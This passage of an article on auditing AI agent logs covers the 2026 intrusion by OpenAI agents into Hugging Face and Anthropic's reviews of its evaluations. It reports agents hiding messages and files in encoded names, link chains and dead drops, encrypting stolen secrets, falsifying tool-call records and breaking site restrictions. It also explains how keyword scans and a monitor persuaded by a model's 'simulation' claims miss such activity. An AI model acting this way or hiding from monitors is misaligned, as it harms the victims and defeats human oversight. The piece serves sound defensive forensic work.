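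The prefix worked well because the agents used it consistently, but it covers only this message board. Agents also wrote to one another in other parts of Artifactory, including the property fields attached to stored items, and sometimes on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through Artifactory.

### Transcripts that the first search missed

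Keyword searches also determined which transcripts the researchers could read. OpenAI had assembled the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used. This set contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack.

Wijk and colleagues noticed the gap when they tried to trace messages on the message board back to the transcripts in which agents had written them. They took 100 random messages, picked out the 15 about the attack, and at first found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI later found the transcripts for six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

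OpenAI then searched more widely for transcripts that contained the board's path followed by "zz". This search found 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely source of six more. They estimate that the final set covers just over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the missing activity comes from transcripts that end early or lost a section when an agent's computing environment reset.

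### Files in hundreds of pieces

Most of the 1.2 million names weren't messages in words. They were pieces of files, which the agents had encoded as text and spread over hundreds or thousands of directory names. Wijk and colleagues rebuilt them with a program that worked roughly like this:

1. Find names that contain a piece number and a long run of base64 characters.
2. Group the names that share a prefix, and sort each group by piece number.
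3. Join the encoded text and decode it.
4. Test the result against many known file types.
5. Count it as complete if it is a valid file, or as incomplete if it only has clear signs of being one.

The patterns in step 1 were deliberately loose, so the later steps had to remove the false matches.

| Result | Files or groups | Directory names used | Share of all "zz" names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file | 4,489 | 619,366 | 51.6% |
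| Incomplete or corrupted file | 1,366 | 428,803 | 35.7% |
| Group with no clear sign of a file | 918 | 33,271 | 2.8% |
| Single name that looked like a piece | 13,088 | 13,088 | 1.1% |

Nearly a quarter of the recognised files were incomplete or corrupted. These averaged 314 pieces, compared with 138 for the complete ones. A file with more pieces is more likely to lose one. If each piece had a 99.9% chance of surviving, a file of 138 pieces would be complete 87% of the time and one of 314 pieces 73% of the time. Some agents also stopped posting before the last piece.

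About 77% of the complete files were in gzip format, so searching the names for the base64 forms of a keyword would have missed the keyword in those files. But an investigator can search for H4sI, the base64 form of the bytes that normally begin a gzip file. Another 117 complete files were in xz format and 22 were in bzip2, and bulk_extractor can't decompress either format. Another 1,082 gzip files were incomplete, but ordinary software can usually recover their text up to the first missing piece.

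"Complete" means that the program rebuilt a valid file, but a person can't always read it. Twenty-eight of the complete files began with "Salted__", the header that OpenSSL, a common encryption program, puts on files it encrypts with a password. In base64, a file with this header starts with U2FsdGVkX1. A search for that string finds the encrypted files, but the investigator still needs the password to open them.

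### Encrypted output in public repositories

The agents had used two public Hugging Face repositories as dead drops, places to leave files for later collection. These gave HiddenLayer, the company that found the fake OpenAI repository in May, its own evidence. Its monitoring listed 544 objects in the repositories and retrieved 510 (HiddenLayer, *Dead Drops in Public*, 2026). The researchers read the files without running any of them.

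The agents encrypted the secrets they collected and the results of their reconnaissance, but they usually sent status messages as unencrypted gzip. Anyone who decompressed those messages could read command labels in ordinary words. Most of the infrastructure names in HiddenLayer's report come from these messages.

HiddenLayer couldn't read a significant portion of the payloads because their encryption used a method called RSA key transport. A program using this method makes a new random key for each file, encrypts the file with it, and then encrypts that key with a public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt the random key. The program needs only the public key, so an investigator who finds the program still can't read its output.

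The encryption also included an HMAC, a check value that depends on the key. An investigator who finds a possible key can test it against the HMAC, because a wrong key will almost certainly fail the check.

HiddenLayer's files cover eight hours and 36 minutes, or about 8% of the intrusion. They contain no trace of how the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, although Hugging Face had already published an account of it. HiddenLayer therefore doesn't treat the missing evidence as a sign that those events didn't happen.

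### More than 80,000 payloads from short links

A larger public collection came to light in September. Engineers at Parse, a startup that turns websites into data, were looking for signs that OpenAI's agents had used their product. In the records of a service that scans web addresses, they found a dozen links from a public link shortener. Each link led to a page with a fragment of base64 and the identifier of the next link. The engineers followed the chain, decoded the fragments, and got a Python script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

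They collected the shortener's links from the days of the attack and wrote programs to follow the chains. Researchers from other groups, including Palisade Research, worked with them on the resulting study, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026. The agents had made almost a million links, from which the team decoded more than 80,000 payloads. The decoded payloads averaged at most about 12 links each, since some links belonged to payloads the team couldn't decode.

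The agents used hundreds of encoding formats. Some fragments were simple base64, while others had several layers of encoding and compression around an encrypted block. The keys to those blocks were only in other chains, so a program that processes each chain once, in order, could fail on a block before finding its key. A decoding pass over such data should save every key it finds and try the unread blocks again at the end. Even 100 keys and 10,000 blocks make only a million attempts, which a computer can manage.

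Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads were duplicates of ones it already had from its own investigation, but said it hadn't known about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. The match is good evidence that the team decoded the payloads correctly, but it doesn't show that either collection is complete. The team withheld the blocks it couldn't decode in case they contained sensitive information.

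### Which method finds which evidence

None of the investigators published a comparison of search methods, so the table below is an analysis based on how the agents stored each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Would plain keywords find it? | What else the search needs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Yes, in a list of directory names | Underscores treated as spaces |
| Files in numbered pieces | Rarely | Parsing to put the pieces in order, then decoding |
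| Scripts in chains of short links | Rarely | Parsing to follow the links, then decoding and sometimes a recovered key |
| Commands with gzip inside base64 | Only the names of the decoding functions | Decoding, in two steps |
| Status messages in the public repositories | No | Decompression |
| Secrets and reconnaissance results in the same repositories | No | A recovered private key |
| A stolen 16 MB archive, encrypted and split into five parts | No | All five parts in order, and a recovered key |
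| Data that an agent received as an image | No | Text recognition, or reading the pixels directly |

OpenAI's technical report describes the archive and the image. The image is easy to overlook during decoding, because its base64 decodes to a valid picture and the program may stop there.

Plain keyword searches worked very well for stolen credentials once an investigator had readable files, because nobody rewords a long random key. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Until then, the two companies hadn't known that they were probably investigating the same incident.

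### Code that may never have run

A decoded script shows what an agent intended, but the script may have failed or never run. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told the magazine that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service with `DryRun=True`, a setting used to simulate an action. A keyword search for a deletion command would find these requests, and an investigator who read only the matching words could report deletions that never took place.

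OpenAI gives two similar examples. In the first, an agent confirmed that a method for running commands on Hugging Face's machines would work but didn't use it then. An agent did use it later that day. In the second, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run it.

The short links have the same limitation. They contain scripts for solving CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out robots, and for searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says it isn't clear whether these attempts succeeded. OpenAI's report does list Hugging Face's messaging platform among the services the agents accessed, but it doesn't show which of the decoded searches returned anything.

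Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so the recorded command or its output wasn't the real one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones. An earlier check for deception had missed the falsified calls. After follow-up analysis turned up examples, the researchers checked every transcript for tampering and identified the 96.

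To show that a command ran, an investigator needs a record that the agent couldn't easily change, such as a server's own log. Matching that record to the agent's transcript requires times, but the transcripts had none for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from points where the current time appeared in a transcript, such as the output of the `date` command. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times nearby.

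## Testing a search before relying on an empty result

The investigators at Hugging Face knew that an intrusion had happened, so they could tell when a search returned too little. An auditor checking for a leak that may never have happened can't judge an empty result this way, because a failed search and a search of clean data both return nothing. To tell them apart, the auditor has to apply the methods in a sensible order, record what each one couldn't handle, and test the whole process on planted payloads.

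### The procedure in order

1. List every file and record that the search should cover, and work on a copy.
2. Parse each file by the rules of its format, and count the files that fail.
3. Normalise the recovered text and the keywords to the same Unicode form.
4. Search for the plain keywords, their hex forms and their three trimmed base64 forms, in both the parsed text and the raw bytes.
5. Run a decoding pass with explicit limits on depth and size, and send each output back to step 2.
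6. Check the entropy of whatever remains, and look at the unusual regions.
7. Label the language of each message, and search in every language that occurs.
8. Read the matches in context, and record the forensic path of each one.

Some of these steps only work in this order. Normalising a raw JSON log doesn't change "contrase\u00f1a", because the text is all ASCII until a parser decodes the escape. Language labelling has to follow decoding, because a language detector can't recognise a Russian message in an attachment that is still in base64.

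At every step, the number of files processed plus the number skipped should equal the number the step started with. Suppose an auditor lists 10,000 log files, of which 9,940 parse correctly, 35 are damaged and 25 are encrypted. If the script skips the other 60 and prints only "no matches", the auditor may believe the search covered all 10,000.

The list itself needs checking against a record that the search didn't produce, such as a job schedule or a bill. In the Cybench example from Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 challenges ten times each, so a complete database has 400 samples, and one with 397 is missing three. Dubois and colleagues also checked that every combination of evaluation and model had the same number of samples. They did this for consistency, but the same check reveals missing logs.

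An auditor can stop after one verified match if the question is only whether the payload is present, but not if it is how far a leaked key has spread, since other copies may be in other forms. An auditor can also skip a step that can't apply. For instance, a random access key has no translation, so a search for the key itself doesn't need step 7. An auditor who runs out of time can stop too, but the result then covers only the finished steps. An empty result from step 4 never justifies skipping step 5, because the decoding pass is meant to find what step 4 misses.

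### Lawyers who found a fifth of the documents

People are poor judges of how much their own searches miss. Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), the classic study of this problem, examined searches made for lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The collection held about 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request and had the searches revised until they believed they had them, but on average the searches had found only about 20%.

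Blair and Maron measured this by sampling documents that the searches hadn't returned, from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing they came from the samples. Because the sampling left out the rest of the collection, the true share may have been lower than 20%.

The software worked correctly, but people in the documents used words the lawyers hadn't thought of. Those involved in the accident at the centre of the case often called it something milder, such as a "situation" or a "difficulty". About 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, which probably made the lawyers more confident, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant documents the searches missed.

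The study is old, and its documents were ordinary English text. But an auditor who picks keywords for an AI log faces the same problem and also has to account for encoded text and other languages.

### How NIST tests search tools

To measure what a search misses, a tester needs data whose contents are already known. NIST's Computer Forensic Tool Testing project creates disk images with known strings in ordinary files, deleted files and unused space, using several character encodings. A tester runs a tool on the image and compares the results with the list of planted strings. NIST's 2018 trials revealed the missed UTF-16 words this way, and a user of that tool would have had no other sign that anything was wrong.

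In *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a draft NIST review of the science behind digital forensics, Lyle, Guttman and colleagues consider the field's methods reliable when people use them appropriately. They also warn that an investigation may not find all the evidence, and that two examiners can find different things and both be correct.

When two searches each find something, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose one examiner finds 40 relevant messages and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second examiner found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the searches were independent, the second examiner's 30 messages are also about 60% of the total, so the total is about 50. Together the examiners found 46, so about four are probably missing. This estimate of missing messages is usually too low, because two examiners who both forget to search for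 hex-encoded text will miss the same messages. The method also doesn't work when both searches find nothing.

A tool that passes on NIST's images can find the kinds of string that NIST planted, but it may still miss a base64 string in a compressed log, and the auditor may still have chosen the wrong settings.

### Planting payloads in the investigator's own data

A seeded test applies NIST's method to a copy of the data the auditor has to search. The auditor, or preferably a colleague who won't run the search, plants payloads in the copy and lists their locations. The searcher runs the full procedure without seeing the list, and then the two compare the results with it.

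The planted payload should resemble the real one in length and characters, because searches miss short and long strings for different reasons. For a leaked key, the test should use fake keys in the same format. For an ordinary word such as "password", a made-up eight-letter word is better than the word itself, because real occurrences would be counted along with the planted ones.

Each combination of form and depth is a separate class, such as plain base64, base64 inside base64, or gzip inside base64. If the decoding pass has a limit of five layers, it is worth planting copies at five layers and at six. The search should find the copies at five and miss those at six, which confirms that the limit works as the auditor expects.

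Translated payloads need different wording from the keyword list. If the auditor plants the same translations that the search looks for, the test will always succeed. It is better to ask several speakers of the language to write the message in their own words without seeing the keywords.

The places matter as much as the forms. Realistic ones include:

- the arguments of a tool call, where JSON text may sit inside another JSON string;
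- tool outputs, image attachments and metadata;
- file and directory names;
- the last record of a log that a crash has cut off;
- in a disk image, deleted files and the unused space after a file ends.

Varying the position within these places is also important. Software is mostly deterministic, so 60 identical copies in identical surroundings amount to one test. For example, a base64 search that doesn't allow for line breaks will miss "password" when a break splits its encoded form, which happens in 7 of its 57 possible positions with 76-character lines. If the auditor encodes the word alone each time, it always starts a line, and the search finds all 60 copies. If the auditor plants the word at 60 random positions in longer text, the chance that the search finds every copy is (50/57)⁶⁰, or about 1 in 2,600, so the test will almost certainly reveal the fault.

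### What 60 out of 60 means

Suppose a search really misses 5% of the payloads in a class. It finds any one copy with a probability of 0.95, and all 60 planted copies with a probability of

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If a search missed 5% of a class of content, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding all 60 test copies. So if the search finds all 60, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that class is below 5%. The exact limit is the miss rate m for which (1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of copies gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

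| Planted copies, all found | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation treats the planted copies as a random sample of the ways the payload could occur in that class. If the auditor plants copies only in tool outputs, the limit applies only to tool outputs.

It also says nothing about classes that the auditor didn't plant. A total across all classes can hide this. Here is a set of invented results for one search:

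| Class | Planted | Found | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Base64 | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Base64 inside base64 | 60 | 59 | 7.7% |
| Gzip inside base64 | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Hex | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Russian translation | 60 | 41 | 43% |

This search found 280 of 360 copies, or 78%, but that total doesn't show that it missed all 60 hex copies. The hex decoder never ran, perhaps because it is off by default. If the auditor had left hex out of the test, the total would have been 280 of 300, or 93%, even though the search still couldn't find hex copies.

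After fixing a fault, the auditor should plant new copies and repeat the test, since a search adjusted to find particular copies will find those copies. Testing many classes also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in all of 20 classes at once, the auditor needs to plant 117 copies in each class, and the search must find every one.

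How much an empty result should change the auditor's mind depends on the miss rate. Suppose the auditor thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that the data contains one copy of the payload. If the search misses 5% of such payloads, an empty result reduces that chance to about 1.2%:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

With a miss rate of 80%, like that of the lawyers' searches, the chance only falls from 20% to about 17%.

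Reading a random sample of the unflagged records, as Blair and Maron did, is a useful supplement to the seeded test because it can turn up forms that nobody thought to plant. But it can't replace that test when the payload is rare. If an auditor reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a collection of a million transcripts could still include nearly 10,000 that contain the payload.

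### Transcripts that Anthropic's first review didn't cover

A seeded test measures matching gaps, where the search reads the right data but doesn't detect the payload. Coverage gaps, where the search never reads the data, need a different check. Anthropic's 2026 reviews of its own evaluations are a well-documented example of such gaps.

Anthropic began its review of about 141,000 runs on 23 July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, and says it identified three incidents the next day. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth incident was among the transcripts that this review missed.

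By this account, the main problem was that the review hadn't included the right transcripts, so a better pattern for recognising intrusions would not have found the fourth incident in July. The account doesn't explain why the AI agent that carried out the search passed over them. A second collection of transcripts, which the company was putting together for METR, revealed the gap.

Anthropic's earlier practice left a larger gap. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Three of the four incidents each happened in a single run, so a review of a random tenth of the runs would have a 10% chance of including the run for any one of those three.

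To check for gaps in a search's coverage, an auditor can start a harmless evaluation run with a unique marker in each environment, including those that outside partners operate, and confirm that each marker reaches the data to be searched. Planting payloads in transcripts already on the search list can't reveal these gaps, because it doesn't test whether other transcripts are missing from the list.

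### What the scan of 481 million transcripts shows

Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts from its security research team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). The first stage looked for signs such as web and IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again.

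The wider scan greatly reduced the coverage gap. It also found all four incidents the company already knew about, which served as an accidental seeded test. But finding four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 53%. The incidents were also similar, because the same outside partner had built all the evaluations and every run involved at least ten hours of work. They show little about how well the scan would find a short incident in a different environment.

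Misses also add up in a two-stage scan. If each stage finds 95% of what it should, the two together find about 90%. An auditor who tests such a scan with planted copies should count only the copies that pass both stages.

Anthropic's description of the scan doesn't mention decoding, so we can only infer how it would handle an encoded address. A typical pattern for IP addresses matches four numbers separated by dots, such as 203.0.113.7, an address reserved for examples. In base64, that address is MjAzLjAuMTEzLjc=, which contains no dots, so the pattern would miss it. A pattern for "https://" would also miss a base64-encoded web address, unless the first stage included the three base64 forms of those characters.

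This would matter less for incidents like the four known ones. The first stage flags a whole transcript if it contains a single sign, and an agent that works on the internet for ten hours will almost certainly leave some address in plain text, if only in an error message. A short transcript with one encoded command and no readable output is more likely to be missed. Adding the encoded forms to the first stage would take little work. Another option is to compare the transcripts with network logs, which record the address that a machine contacted however the agent wrote it. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed both kinds of record more thoroughly.

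### A reviewer that believed the transcript

The second stage can also fail, because a language model reading a transcript may accept the transcript's description of itself. To test this, Anthropic took the three incidents it had first reported and replayed them to one of its monitoring systems, which combines instructions for Claude Opus 4.8 with a second filter. A different system had reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts.

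In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public site. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

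Removing the reasoning isn't always better. In another of the incidents, an internal research model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would likely have missed the case otherwise. An auditor could run the reviewer twice, with and without the reasoning, and keep whatever either run flags. A seeded test should also include transcripts in which the agent insists that its actions are harmless.

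### Cases that came to light in October

On 9 October, a month after the report on the large scan, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms it shouldn't have, and in others it got around restrictions on data.

The case with the most precise dates is a false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports the police department's account that the tip arrived on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that the company found the incidents in late September, but doesn't say what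 kind of search found them. It is therefore unclear whether the large scan covered these transcripts and, if it did, whether it passed over them as minor.

Either way, the October cases don't contradict the September result. The scan had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", and Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. But a reader who remembered the result as "no other cases" would have been wrong. The meaning of an empty result depends on the definition of a match as well as on the data and the decoders.

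Some of the October cases also involved URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one. A general pattern for web addresses matches a short link, but a search for the destination site's name doesn't match the link itself. An auditor searching for visits to a particular site should include short links among the planted forms.

### Reporting an empty result

A report of an empty result should contain enough detail for a reader to work out what the search could have missed:

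- the question, including what would have counted as a match;
- the data covered, with its dates and the number of files, and how the auditor checked that the list was complete;
- the decoders that ran, with their versions and their limits on depth and size;
- the languages searched, and the method used for each;
- the regions that nobody could read, such as damaged files, encrypted archives and the reasoning fields that AI companies encrypt;
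- the results of the seeded test for each class, and the classes that the auditor didn't test.

Anthropic's August report gives an example of a carefully limited finding. The company ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations to look for models that broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. It reported no examples among the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling. It added that models had used various configuration mistakes, but that none of these had compromised outside systems. The limit to its own tooling is essential because the July incidents took place in a partner's environment.

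For the invented search above, after the auditor had turned on the hex decoder and repeated that part of the test, the report might read:

> The search looked for the access phrase, or a direct translation of it, in the agent logs from May. It covered 9,940 of 10,000 files and found no match. The other 60 files remain unread because 35 are damaged and 25 are encrypted. The job schedule lists 10,000 runs, which matches the number of files. The search covered English and Russian, and decoded hex, base64, gzip and ZIP to a depth of five layers. In a test with 60 planted copies in each class, it found all 60 in plain text, hex, base64, and gzip inside base64, but only 59 in double base64 and 41 in Russian. The test did not include paraphrases, other languages or text in images.

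The phrase is therefore unlikely to be in the 9,940 files in plain English or in any of the encodings tested. The evidence that it is absent in Russian is much weaker, because the search missed nearly a third of the planted translations. If the agents had Russian-speaking users, the next step would be to have a language model or a Russian speaker read those users' conversations.
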